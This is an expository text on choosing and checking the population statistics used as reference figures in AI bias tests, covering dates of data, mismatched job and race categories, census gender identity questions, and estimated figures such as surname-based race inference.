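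The Court did not decide which area was right. It sent the case back to the trial court with a list of questions, including whether the city's policy had drawn away teachers who might have applied to Hazelwood, and whether Black teachers in the city would have preferred to work in the suburbs. It also allowed for an intermediate figure. The shortfall passes two standard deviations once the reference share exceeds about 6.1%, and three once it exceeds about 7.7%, so the hiring figures would suggest discrimination unless the right share were very close to Hazelwood's. Justice Stevens, who dissented, noted that some other districts in the county had teaching staffs that were 10% Black. At 10%, the shortfall is 4.2 standard deviations.

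Stevens would have included the city, since about a third of the teachers hired in one recent year lived there. He also argued that hiring 15 Black teachers when 23 would be expected still pointed toward discrimination, so it could not clear the district. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the decision to send the case back, made a similar point, saying that at worst the 5.7% figure would fail to strengthen the government's case. Even against 5.7%, the number of Black teachers on Hazelwood's whole staff was more than five standard deviations too low in both years, though many of the staff had been hired before the law applied.

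The case shows that a statistical result can depend on which area is used for comparison, but the court's method of settling the area does not transfer easily to AI. A court can look at where an employer's staff live to see where it recruits. An image generator has no recruitment area, so a tester has to choose a comparison area based on how the images are used.

### Five dates

The teachers' figures also had a problem with time. They came from the 1970 census, while the hiring took place from 1972 to 1974, and the Court asked whether the city's policy had already been in force in 1970. A bias test can involve five different dates:

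| Date | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data collection | The workforce changes afterwards, so the figure goes out of date |
| Publication | A new report contains old data, or the publisher later revises the figure |
| Revision of job categories | The same label covers different people before and after |
| Writing of the training text | The model learns from descriptions of an earlier period |
| Period that the prompt implies | A current figure is the wrong comparison for a scene set in the past |

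Two papers from 2026 show how the year of the figures affects a comparison. Gupta and Brown used US averages for 2023, when women were 31% of chief executives. Zheng and colleagues used the averages for 2025, when women were 33.0%. A model that portrayed 40% of CEOs as women would be nine points above the 2023 figure and seven points above the 2025 figure. Some of the two-point rise between those years may be noise, because both figures come from a sample survey.

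A two-point difference in the reference figures hardly matters in Gupta and Brown's study. They made 100 images for each occupation and model, so each percentage of women has a 95% margin of error of up to 9.8 points either way. On average over all 20 occupations, the four versions of Stable Diffusion showed fewer women than the labour statistics, by between 20.4 points (SD 3 Medium, the newest) and 31.2 points (SDXL, the worst). The 10.8-point difference between these two versions would be the same with data from any year, because both are compared with the same reference figures.

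A recent publication can contain old figures. The chart of doctors that MSD reprinted comes from OECD statistics for 2025, but its figure for Luxembourg dates from 2017. Publishers also change figures after releasing them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that the bureau planned to revise all of its January 2026 estimates from this survey on 6 March, when it updated the population totals it uses to scale the survey's answers. Testers who downloaded the January figures before and after that revision could have obtained different numbers.

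Revising categories can change the figures even when the workforce hasn't changed. In January 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new industry classification without revising its older data, so the 2024 and 2025 figures for women's share of an industry are based on different classifications. The revision did not change the occupation categories, so it does not explain the rise among chief executives. The OECD chart has similar breaks in some countries' series in 2020, 2021 or 2023.

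### When the model learned and what the prompt asks

The date of the training text matters most to someone who wants to know why a model behaves as it does. A model trained mostly on older descriptions of doctors may accurately reproduce the workforce of that time. Garg and colleagues dealt with this in their work on word embeddings by comparing texts from each decade with census figures from the same period. That is harder for a modern model, whose training text spans many years in unknown proportions. A tester who only wants to compare the output with today's workforce can ignore the training date and use current figures.

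The problem is greater for tests that compare models with opinion surveys, because opinions can change quickly. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how Americans with particular combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans, would answer survey questions. The real answers came from Pew Research Center surveys conducted between 2017 and 2021. One question asked how much people worried about paying their bills, and 34% of the public said "a lot". If a newer model gave a different percentage, the difference could be an error or an accurate estimate for a later year.

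Rennard and Xypolopoulos's main finding is that the models tend to use only one trait at a time. In 75% to 82% of cases where a prompt gave two traits, the model's errors were more like its errors for one of them than like the two sets combined. A general shift in opinion since 2021 probably weakens this result only a little, because it would push the errors for almost every group in the same direction, and they measured how similar the errors for unrelated groups were so that they could allow for it. A shift within one group, such as the supporters of one party, would be harder to separate from a mistake by the model. They limit their claims about how real opinions combine to US surveys from those years and say that applying them elsewhere is untested.

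*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys from more than 30 countries, with a different year for each of ten topics. The family questions date from 2012 and the health questions from 2021. GPT-4o matched the real respondent's answer on 44.3% of the citizenship questions, from 2014, and 35.3% of the health questions. Wang and colleagues think uneven training data explain such differences between topics. But the topics also differ in year and in number of countries (33 for citizenship and 28 for health), and random guessing would have scored 25.9% on citizenship and 21.2% on health. That difference in guessing scores accounts for about half of the nine-point gap. An average over all ten topics combines results from different years, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed data cannot show longer-term changes in attitudes.

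Most prompts imply the present without stating it. When a prompt sets a scene in the past, an old figure can be correct. For a hospital drama set in 1990, the OECD average of 29% women doctors is a better comparison than the 2023 figure of over 50%. Zheng and colleagues likewise treat historical reconstruction as a separate use that can justify comparing the output with the people who held the job.

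### The month missing from the US survey

The US averages for 2025 leave out October because of the federal government shutdown, which lasted from 1 October to 12 November. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, interviewers did not collect the missing answers later, so there are no estimates for the fourth quarter either.

The missing October data makes very little difference to an annual share. If employment is about equal from month to month, October contributes one-twelfth of the average. To move the share of women among chief executives by one percentage point, the October share would have to differ from the average of the other months by 12 points, which is hardly plausible for one month. The gap is therefore no reason to go back to the 2023 figure.

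In November, the response rate also fell to 64.0%, the lowest in the series, from an average of 68.4% over the previous 12 months. A quarter of the households were taking part for the first time, twice the normal proportion. The bureau estimates that these and other effects made the standard error for the unemployment rate 1.23 times as large as in September. An annual average also reduces the effect of these problems, but a tester who uses figures for one month should avoid November 2025 if another month will do.

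The missing October 2025 figures affected more specialised comparisons more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupation table for October 2026 has dashes in place of the October 2025 figures, so it cannot show the change over a year. The October survey also normally includes extra questions about education. *A Missing Piece*, from IPUMS, a research service that distributes survey data, concludes that nobody collected those answers in 2025. A tester who needs them will have to use another year or source.

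### When an older local figure is better

Sometimes the only figure for the right country is old, while a recent one exists for another country. The better choice is the one closer to the current local share, which the tester doesn't know but can often place within limits. If the local share has been moving toward the foreign figure, the old local figure remains closer as long as

change since the local figure < ½ × difference between the foreign and local figures

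If the local share has been moving away from the foreign figure, the local figure is closer however old it is.

A tester who needs the share of women among Luxembourg's doctors in 2023 could use Luxembourg's own figure for 2017, 36%, or the OECD average for 2023, just over 50%. The OECD average would be closer only if Luxembourg's share had risen by more than about seven points, half the difference, in those six years. That is about 1.2 points a year, nearly twice the average pace across the OECD from 1990 to 2015. Growth that fast is possible, since the OECD names neighbouring Belgium among the countries with especially rapid growth, but without evidence of it the older local figure is the safer choice.

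Women held 27.9% of chief executive jobs in the US in 2015, so a tester who used that figure for 2025 would be 5.1 points too low. A foreign figure from 2025 would be closer only if it fell between 27.9% and 38.1%. In an occupation where women's share varies between countries as much as it does in medicine, a foreign figure could easily be off by more than 5.1 points.

An old local figure is a poor choice if the occupation has changed abruptly, for example after a new law on who may practise, or if a revision has changed which workers the category includes. It is also less useful for opinions on current events, though a recent foreign survey may be no better. In these cases, a tester can change the date in the prompt to match the figure and ask for a doctor in Luxembourg in 2017. This makes the comparison fair, but the result measures how the model depicts 2017 and may not hold for a prompt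 about the present.

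## Do the statistic and the bias test count the same people in the same way?

A statistic from the right country and year can still cover a different group of people from the bias test, or classify them differently. For example, a tester might ask for a scientist when the closest official category is "life, physical, and social science occupations". The test might also use software to judge gender from faces, while the survey behind the statistic asked people for their sex. These mismatches are easy to overlook because both numbers appear under the same heading.

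### Job titles that cover several kinds of work

Gupta and Brown studied four versions of Stable Diffusion and had to match each of 20 job titles to an occupation in the US labour statistics. They used five phrasings per title, such as "a photo of a scientist" and "a headshot of a scientist". Men appeared in 76.4% of the 8,000 images, and in 57.6% even for the ten occupations they classed as historically female.

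Most of the matches look straightforward, since librarians and firefighters have categories of their own. Scientists do not. Gupta and Brown matched them to the whole group of life, physical and social science occupations, in which 48% of workers are women. By their approximate figures, women are 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists, who all belong to that group. Women made up between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the version, so the gap changes a lot with the category:

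| Comparison group | Women in the group | Gap for the version with most women (18%) | Gap for the version with fewest (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | about 20% | −2 points | −19 points |
| All science occupations | 48% | −30 points | −47 points |
| Biologists | about 50% | −32 points | −49 points |
| Psychologists | about 75% | −57 points | −74 points |

Gupta and Brown argue that such ambiguities do not affect the direction of their findings. That is true of nearly everything in this table, though the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The exception on direction is the version that drew 18 women in 100 images. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from 12% to 27%, so its output is consistent with the share of women among physicists.

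The data can't show which group is the right comparison. DeepFace, the software that labelled the images, estimated only gender and race, so nobody recorded what kind of scientist each image showed. A typical picture of a scientist probably shows a laboratory, which would make psychologists an odd comparison and put the right figure somewhat below 48%. Separate prompts for a physicist, a biologist and a psychologist would be better, because each could be compared with its own category.

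"Babysitter" has the opposite problem, because the official list has no such occupation. Gupta and Brown used childcare workers, 94% of whom are women. The category includes nursery staff, and the labour survey leaves out anyone under 16, so it misses some of the teenagers whom the word brings to mind. Still, this match probably does little harm. The true share can't be more than six points higher, and paid childcare is mostly women's work under any name. The danger in a loose match depends on how much the candidate categories differ, which is why "scientist" is the worse case even though its match looks better on paper. (The paper also averages two categories for "cleaner", and a calculated figure has problems of its own.)

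Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, avoided most of this by starting from the official list of occupations. They used a language model to shorten the longer titles, then gave five image generators prompts for all 575 occupations. The BLS publishes women's share for only 365 of them, so the other 210 had no reference figure.

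For the 365 occupations, Girrbach and colleagues checked whether each image generator increased or reduced the majority gender's share. In occupations with a male majority, Flux increased it 86% of the time and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 82% of the time. In occupations with a female majority, Flux increased it 61% of the time and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 41% of the time. With this many occupations, the overall result depends less on any one doubtful match.

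A tester could avoid job categories altogether by comparing the output with parity, but this can change which model looks better. It also counts a large female majority as bias even in an occupation that has one. Gupta and Brown calculated how far each version's share of men was from 50% in each occupation. The average distance was almost the same for the oldest version, SD 1.5 (28.9 points), and the newest, SD 3 Medium (29.1 points). Compared with the labour statistics, SD 3 Medium was clearly closer, underrepresenting women by an average of 20.4 points, against 27.1 for SD 1.5.

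Language models' results are often so extreme that the exact category hardly affects the direction of the gap. Van der Linden and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker in the typical occupation the same gender. If a model's output is 0% or 100% women, the gap has the same direction for every reference figure in between. Job titles also can't easily explain some less extreme results. Women are 23% of chefs in the official figures, but all four models made 59% to 100% of their chefs women.

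Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a model may interpret a job title differently from the BLS. They reply that the largest gaps occur in clear-cut jobs such as housekeeper and security guard, and that their conclusions hold when they drop the occupations where a group's official share is highest or lowest. The second reply is fairly weak, because a job with an ambiguous title can easily have a share in between.

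### Perceived gender and reported sex

An image test records how a person looks. Girrbach and colleagues used one program to find each person in an image and crop a rectangle around them, so that the background would influence the label less. A second model then labelled each person "female", "male" or "unclear". Its labels matched existing human labels on 228 of 229 images. In a smaller check, one of Gupta and Brown looked at 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48.

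These checks show that software and people agree about appearance, whereas the labour survey records the sex that workers report. This difference matters very little for a comparison of women with men. If a share *d* of the population has a gender that differs from their sex, switching definitions can change the share of women by at most *d*. Changes in the two directions partly cancel out, and estimates of *d* for several countries are around half a percent, which is far smaller than a gap of 30 points.

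The difference matters much more when testing how often a model depicts non-binary people. When Girrbach and colleagues added "nonbinary" to the possible answers, the labelling model chose it for 332 of 5,675,715 detected people, or about one in 17,000. This count can't show how many non-binary people the generators depicted, so comparing it with a survey can't show that they are almost absent. A survey counts people who describe themselves as non-binary, and many of them would look like a man or a woman to a stranger. The researchers also point out that the labelling model rarely uses the category.

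Written characters are easier to classify because the text can state their identity. Zheng and colleagues matched "woman" to the female category in population statistics and "man" to the male one, and did not assign other identities to either. They described this matching as a proxy and left gender out of their main score.

### Britain's census question on gender identity

Even a survey with a direct question about identity may not measure it well. The 2021 census of England and Wales included a voluntary question for people aged 16 and over: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" Those who ticked "No" could write in their identity. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) recorded 262,112 people, 0.54% of those eligible, as having a gender different from their sex. In their reports on the results, both the ONS and the regulator call all of these people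 trans.

People whose main language was not English or Welsh made up 10% of the adult population but 29% of those recorded as trans. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) concludes that the question probably confused some people, especially those whose first language was not English. Of the 262,112 people recorded as trans, about 118,000 had given no usable description of their identity.

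Scotland's census, a year later, provided a useful comparison. It asked, "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?", included a short definition of "trans" and gave examples of possible answers. The shares recorded as trans in the two censuses can be worked out from the figures that the OSR reproduces:

| People aged 16 and over | England and Wales, 2021 | Scotland, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
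| Everyone | 0.54% | 0.44% |
| Main language is English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% |
| Other main language, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% |
| Other main language, speaks English badly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% |

Among people whose main language is English, the two questions gave almost the same result. Among those who speak English badly or not at all, the share recorded as trans was nearly five times as high in England and Wales as in Scotland. If speakers of other languages in England and Wales had been recorded as trans at the same rate as English speakers, the overall figure would have been about 0.42% instead of 0.54%. Some of the difference may be real, since people who spoke good English as a second language had a higher rate in Scotland too.

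In the letter *Emma Rourke to Ed Humpherson Gender Identity statistics*, Rourke (2024) of the ONS asked its regulator to change the status of the gender identity estimates from accredited official statistics to "official statistics in development", and the regulator agreed. The change applies only to gender identity, so the census figures for sex, which Zheng and colleagues used for England and Wales, keep their accreditation.

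The national estimate is usable as a rough guide. The OSR considers "1 in 200" consistent with other sources and unlikely to mislead, and ONS (2024) largely agrees. Local figures are less reliable, because the areas with the highest recorded shares also tended to have many people whose first language was not English. If a tester compared characters set in one London borough with that borough's census figure, the result could reflect how well residents understood the question.

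In a small test, chance affects the result more than the choice between 0.42% and 0.54% does. A model that matched the higher figure would produce no trans characters in about 85% of batches of 30. A tester would need thousands of characters to detect even a large shortfall.

Britain has not settled on a replacement question. ONS's *Gathering insights for harmonised standards on sex and gender identity* (2025) describes plans to test wordings, including those from both censuses. The Government Statistical Service's *Gender identity data harmonisation guidance* states that there is currently no final standard. British figures on gender identity from the next few years may therefore come from different questions.

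### How Hispanic workers make the White shortfall look larger

Race categories caused a much larger distortion in van der Linden and colleagues' audit, which compared over 1.5 million profiles from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium with US labour figures for 2023. White workers had the largest average gap, a shortfall of 31 points.

In the labour statistics, a worker who is both Hispanic and White counts in both groups. The models could also give a profile several labels, but they did so for fewer than 1% of workers, and they typically labelled a Hispanic worker only as Hispanic.

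An invented workforce of 100 people shows the effect. Sixty are White and not Hispanic, 12 are Black and not Hispanic, 8 are Asian, and 20 are Hispanic. Of the Hispanic workers, 18 are also White and 2 are also Black. Suppose a model reproduces this workforce perfectly but gives each person only one label:

| Group | Share in official-style figures | Share in the model's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
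| White | 78% | 60% | −18 points |
| Black | 14% | 12% | −2 points |
| Asian | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Total | 120% | 100% | −20 points |

The model has made no mistake about the workforce, yet it appears to leave out almost a quarter of the White workers. Adding up the gaps reveals the problem, because they sum to a negative number when each person has one label but the official categories overlap.

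In the real audit, the average gaps for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian workers add up to −31 − 9 + 17 + 12 = −11 points. If nearly every profile had exactly one of the four labels, the official shares must add up to about 111% on average. In that case, overlapping categories account for at least 11 points of the apparent shortfalls. The US figures count most Hispanic workers as White, so nearly all of those points fall in the White column, where they would explain a little over a third of the 31-point shortfall.

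The overlap could be larger than 11 points, because the official table omits some groups, such as Native Americans, which lowers the total. If 3% of workers belong to omitted groups, for example, the overlap is 14 points. Appendix C of the paper lists the excess over 100% for each occupation. The values range from 10 to 40 points (33 for cooks), which also suggests an average above 11.

The double counting also can't exceed the Hispanic share, which is 18.7% of US residents in the census figures that Zheng and colleagues used. If the share is similar in the 41 occupations, the overlap explains at most about 19 of the 31 points. The models would still underrepresent White workers, but by roughly 12 to 20 points instead of 31.

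How much this matters depends on the model. At the occupation with the median White share, Gemini fell 44.3 points short and DeepSeek 17.7. The overlap is the same for every model, so it can't explain the difference of almost 27 points between them. But it could explain most or all of DeepSeek's shortfall, so someone who tested only DeepSeek might have reported a serious problem that came largely from the categories.

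The findings for the other groups are more reliable. Few Hispanic workers in the US count as Black, so the overlap explains little of the 9-point shortfall of Black workers. Double counting only raises the official shares, so it can't explain why the models produce too many Hispanic and Asian workers relative to these figures. For example, 99.9% of the housekeepers Gemini generated were Hispanic, and the share of Asian biologists in Mistral's output was 87 points above the official one.

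Van der Linden and colleagues describe a "near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity" in their main text. According to Appendix C, the overlap in the official statistics comes largely from Hispanic workers who also report a race, and the tables do not show how many workers are, say, both Black and White. The data therefore show that models seldom combine Hispanic origin with a race, which is a narrower finding. The overlap also varies by occupation, which may distort the regression slopes.

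A tester could avoid the problem by using figures in which each person appears once. Zheng and colleagues did this for US residents with a census table that puts all Hispanic people in one category and divides everyone else by race:

| Census category | Share of US residents, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino, of any race | 18.7% |
| White, not Hispanic | 57.8% |
| Black, not Hispanic | 12.1% |
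| Asian, not Hispanic | 5.9% |
| Two or more races, not Hispanic | 4.1% |
| All other groups, not Hispanic | 1.4% |

The published BLS occupation table does not have a separate figure for non-Hispanic White workers. The survey's individual records include answers on both race and Hispanic origin, so a tester could use them to count these workers directly.

### Age limits, wording and missing answers

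Two surveys can also disagree because they cover different people or ask different questions. Zheng and colleagues found usable figures on sexual orientation for only six of their 12 countries. After adjustments, the share of people who were not straight was 5.7% in the US, 4.6% in New Zealand, 3.9% in Canada, 3.7% in Australia, 3.4% in England and Wales and 2.1% in Brazil. These gaps are partly due to differences between the surveys. The US figure comes from a health survey of adults, while the England and Wales figure comes from a census question for people aged 16 and over. Canada's source groups pansexual people with bisexual people and, unlike the others, has no separate category for other orientations.

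Two surveys of the same country can differ just as much. The 5.7% for the US comes from the National Health Interview Survey, a government survey. The polling company Gallup reported that 9.3% of US adults identified as LGBTQ+ in 2024. Both figures describe adults, so an age limit does not explain the difference. Counting transgender people explains at most part of it. Gallup's question lists "transgender" alongside the sexual orientations and lets people choose several answers, but only about 1.3% of its respondents said they were transgender, so leaving them all out would still give about 8%. The rest may come from the wording, the sampling or how freely people talk to a pollster.

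If 7% of a model's characters are not straight, that share is 1.3 points above the health survey's figure and 2.3 points below Gallup's. A test that labels only sexual orientation should use the health survey, because its question covers the same thing. Gallup's total suits a test that counts every LGBTQ+ character, including transgender characters who are straight.

Age limits matter when a trait is more common in some generations than in others. Young Americans are far more likely than older ones to identify as LGBTQ+, so including 16-year-olds raises the figure. The figure for chief executives, who tend to be middle-aged, would probably be lower. Age limits also affect comparisons by race. Zheng and colleagues compared characters who all had jobs with census figures for all residents, including children, and American children are more likely than adults to be Hispanic. They acknowledge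 that the age ranges in their sources differ and list this among the measurement problems that collecting more model output cannot solve.

A bias test usually drops outputs with no usable label, so the matching reference figure should also leave out people who did not answer. In England and Wales, 6.0% of those eligible did not answer the census question on gender identity. The published 0.54% counts them in the total, and leaving them out raises it to 0.57%. The change is tiny here, but it grows with the share who did not answer and with the size of the group. If a third of the people in a survey skip a question about religion and 20% of the whole sample say they are religious, leaving out the missing answers raises the figure from 20% to 30%.

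### Residents, drivers or suspects

Researchers who study policing have long disagreed about which population to use in a similar comparison. Suppose 30% of the drivers police stop in a town are Black. The town's residents are the easiest comparison group, but they include people who don't drive and exclude drivers passing through. Counting drivers on the road solves that problem but doesn't show who was speeding. Comparing stops with offenders would address this, but most offences go unrecorded, and arrest records partly reflect where police were already looking.

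The choice of comparison group changed the result in a 2007 study of New York police stops by Greg Ridgeway of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The city's police stopped about half a million pedestrians in 2006. Just over half of them were Black, compared with about a quarter of the city's residents. But when Ridgeway compared the stops with descriptions of crime suspects, he found that police had stopped Black pedestrians 20% to 30% less often than expected.

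Neither comparison settles whether the police discriminated. The resident population doesn't show who was on the street or what officers saw. Suspect descriptions exist only when somebody saw the offender. That is more common in violent crimes, but many stops had nothing to do with a violent crime. Ridgeway also compared individual officers with colleagues who worked in similar places at similar times. That method needs no population figure, but it can't detect a bias that all the officers share.

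People who design bias tests have to make the same choice among residents, current workers and people qualified for a job. Comparing models with each other avoids the choice, as comparing officers does, but both methods miss a bias that the whole group shares. All four models in the persona audit underrepresented Black workers by about 11 points at the median, so comparing them with each other would not have singled out any of them.

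### What conversion tables can and cannot repair

A conversion table, or crosswalk, lists which category in one system corresponds to which in another. It works well when a category has a new name but still covers the same people. For example, Van der Linden and colleagues started from an older list of occupations and replaced categories the BLS no longer used with their 2023 equivalents. A conversion table also works for combining detailed categories into a broader one. If a tester knows how many physicists, biologists and psychologists there are, and how many in each field are women, they can add up the counts and calculate the share of women across all three fields.

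Testers should fix the table before they know the results, or they could adjust it until the gap looks right. Zheng and colleagues set theirs in advance and used it unchanged for all six models. If a label had no match, they did not move it to the nearest category, and they reported how many outputs had a usable match. They made comparisons only where the figures and the table could support them, so they compared race in only five of the 12 countries and religion in 11.

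Splitting a broad category is much harder, because a total doesn't contain its parts. Nobody can work out the share of women among physicists from the 48% for all scientists. The same is true of overlapping categories, although the two shares do set limits. If *W* is the percentage of workers who are White and *H* the percentage who are Hispanic, then

max(0, W + H − 100) ≤ percentage who are both ≤ min(W, H)

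In the invented workforce, 78% of workers are White (*W*) and 20% are Hispanic (*H*), so between 0% and 20% could be both. The share who are White and not Hispanic is therefore between 58% and 78%. A tester who has only these two numbers can report that range, but a conversion table with a single figure would need another source for the share who are both.

A conversion table also can't correct wrong answers. If it matched "No" in the English census to "trans", it would count people who answered "No" because they misunderstood the question. It can't turn a perceived gender into a stated identity, or supply figures on non-binary workers from a survey that had no question about them.

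Changing the test is sometimes easier than converting the figures. The persona audit's form had a single field for ethnicity. If it had used separate fields for race and Hispanic origin, like the separate questions in the labour survey, a model could have described a worker as both White and Hispanic without combining the labels in one field. The official shares would then have needed no correction, as long as the models filled in both fields.

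## Can calculated or estimated figures stand in for missing data?

When no published figure fits the people in a bias test, testers often calculate or estimate one. They may average two job categories, use a statistical model, infer people's race from their names or ask a language model. The table orders these substitutes by how far they are from a direct count.

| Substitute | Error it adds | Is the error usually reported? |
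|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of published categories | Wrong weights, or a mix of jobs that the prompt did not ask for | Rarely, but a reader with the inputs can recalculate it |
| Modelled estimate | Assumptions take the place of data for some countries or years | Sometimes, though seldom for a single value |
| Group inferred from name and address | Some people land in the wrong group, which also distorts differences between groups | Only after a check on people whose group is known |
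| Figure that a language model looked up | Wrong source, year or category | At most as the spread between several models |
| Figure that a language model estimated | Unknown, with no source to trace | Only for the few cases where real data exist |

### The 46% figure for cleaners

Gupta and Brown's test of Stable Diffusion included the job title "cleaner", which US labour statistics split into two categories. By the study's approximate figures, women are 29% of janitors and building cleaners and 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. Gupta and Brown combined these into a weighted average of 46% but did not state the weights.

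The weights follow from the other numbers. If *w* is the janitors' share of all workers in the two categories, then

29w + 89(1 − w) = 46

and *w* is about 72%, or roughly five janitors for every two housekeepers.

That ratio looks about right. Data USA, a website that republishes US government data, gives a 2024 workforce of 2,237,882 in *Janitors & building cleaners* and 957,204 in *Maids & housekeeping cleaners*, a split of 70 to 30.

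The 29% is more doubtful, because two other sources give well above that for women's share of janitors. Data USA gives 34.5%, though it draws on a different government survey from the official labour table, so some disagreement is normal. An occupation table on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, gives 39.7%. Its date is uncertain, but it has the same layout as the official table.

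Using Data USA's numbers for both jobs, the combined share of women is 49.5%. Replacing only the study's janitor figure with 39.7% gives about 54%. The study's 46% is therefore probably a few points too low. The result also depends on the weights. The two jobs' shares are 60 points apart in the study, so moving ten points of weight from one job to the other changes the average by six points. An unweighted average of the study's two shares would be 59%.

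The four versions of Stable Diffusion drew women in 8% to 20% of their pictures of cleaners:

| Reference figure | Women | Gap for the version with most women (20%) | Gap for the version with fewest (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janitors, Gupta and Brown | 29% | −9 points | −21 points |
| Janitors, Data USA | 34.5% | −14.5 points | −26.5 points |
| Janitors, Hugging Face table | 39.7% | −19.7 points | −31.7 points |
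| Both jobs, Gupta and Brown | 46% | −26 points | −38 points |
| Both jobs, Data USA | 49.5% | −29.5 points | −41.5 points |
| Housekeepers, Data USA | 84.5% | −64.5 points | −76.5 points |
| Housekeepers, Gupta and Brown | 89% | −69 points | −81 points |

Every version's share of women is below every candidate figure, as Gupta and Brown point out for their own two categories. But the gap for a single version can range from 9 to 69 points. Gupta and Brown give the range against the 46% figure as 26 to 42 points, but their percentages give 26 to 38. Even the direction of the gap is only just clear for the version with the most women, which drew 20 in 100 images, with a 95% Wilson interval from 13% to just under 29%.

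A less extreme model would have exposed the problem. In a small side test, OpenAI's GPT-image-1 drew 7 women among 20 cleaners, or 35%. That is 6 percentage points above the study's figure for janitors and 11 below its combined figure. Twenty images are too few to say much about GPT-image-1, but if a larger sample had given the same result, whether the model drew too many women or too few would have depended on which figure was used.

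Averaging two jobs also changes what the reference figure means. Gupta and Brown present cleaning as a nearly gender-balanced occupation in which the models do strikingly badly, but the balance appears only in the average of janitors and housekeepers. Neither job is close to balanced on its own. The average is a fair comparison if the generator draws the two jobs in the same proportions as the workforce. A generator that always took "cleaner" to mean "janitor" and drew 29% women would match the study's figure for janitors but still fall 17 points short of the reference.

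### Countries and years without data

Statistical agencies also fill gaps, usually with more care. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, publishes world and regional totals for every year, although many countries survey their workers irregularly or not at all. It takes comparable results from national surveys and fits regressions that relate the missing quantity, such as women's employment, to data available for nearly every country, such as income per person and the age of the population. For a country with surveys in some years, the model estimates the other years. For a country with no surveys, the estimate comes entirely from the pattern in other countries.

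Estimating a figure for a missing year between two surveys is usually safe, but estimating one for a country with no data is riskier because a regression makes unusual countries look typical. If nobody had counted doctors in Estonia or Japan, a model based only on the fact that both countries are rich would estimate that about 50% of doctors in each were women, more than 20 percentage points from the real share in both.

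The ILO's modelled series also covers only broad occupational groups, such as managers or professionals, so it can't supply the share of women among the world's surgeons.

The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, estimates the religious make-up of nearly every country. For each country, it selects censuses or surveys that asked about religion, adjusts for people those sources missed, such as children, and applies the percentages to United Nations population totals. If the best source is old, Pew projects its figures forward using differences in age, births and migration between religious groups.

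The choice of survey question can matter more than the modelling. Pew once estimated that about 52% of people in China had no religion in 2010. Its newer estimate, for 2020, is about 90%, mostly because Pew now counts people as religious only if they formally identify with a religion. If a model gave no religion to 70% of its Chinese characters, that share would be 18 points above the older figure and 20 points below the newer one. A tester could not detect this problem from the margin of error on either estimate.

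Some modelling does little harm to a bias test. For example, the population total behind the US labour survey is updated every year, which can make totals hard to compare between years. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, the population aged 16 and over grows by 1.6 million in 2024 and by 5.1 million in 2025. But women's share of employed people, calculated from the same tables, was 47.1% in both years. An error in the population total affects the number of workers much more than the percentage who are women.

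### Race inferred from surname and address

Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that LinkedIn wants to check whether its AI systems treat racial groups equally, but only about 6% of its US members have told it their race or ethnicity. Those who answered may also differ from those who didn't. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to get right, so LinkedIn chose another method.

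That method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with census tables that show how people with each surname describe their race, then updates those shares using the person's address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50% of people with a certain surname are White, 45% are Black and 5% are from other groups. A person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 10,000 White Americans, six in 10,000 Black Americans and one in 10,000 others. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching number of residents per 10,000 gives 0.50 for White, 2.70 for Black and 0.05 for other groups. Dividing each result by their total of 3.25 gives a 15% probability that the person is White, 83% that they are Black and 2% that they are from another group. The calculation assumes that, within a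 racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

LinkedIn keeps the probabilities rather than assigning each member to a single race. To estimate the Black share of a group, it can add up the members' probabilities of being Black, so someone with a probability of 0.83 counts as 0.83 of a Black member. Osoba and colleagues list known weaknesses of the method, including narrow racial categories and accuracy that varies with age. LinkedIn's version also relies on census tables from 2010.

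In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested methods for estimating race on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race when they registered. Black voters made up 25% of the sample, and adding up BISG probabilities gave a fairly close estimate of 22.5%. When the researchers used surnames alone and gave each voter the single most likely race, they labelled 82% of Black voters as White, so the estimated Black share was only 5.5%.

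A method's error in one population may differ from its error in another. Pipal and colleagues also tested pyethnicity, a program that learned to predict race from names in voter records. The Black share calculated from its probabilities was off by 0.3 percentage points in the sample. When the researchers weighted the sample to match the racial mix of all the state's voters, the share calculated from the same probabilities was off by 5.6 points.

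### A good share and a bad gap

A tester may need a reference figure for a difference between groups, such as how much more often Black voters register as Democrats than White voters do. Estimated probabilities can give the right share of the population for each group and still get that difference badly wrong.

Suppose a town is half White and half Black, and 20% of its White voters and 70% of its Black voters are Democrats. A program gives each voter an 80% probability of belonging to their real group and a 20% probability of belonging to the other. The estimated racial shares are correct, at half and half. But the estimated share of Democrats is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 70 = 30% among White voters and 60% among Black voters. The estimated difference is 30 points instead of the real 50, because each group's estimate includes some people from the other group.

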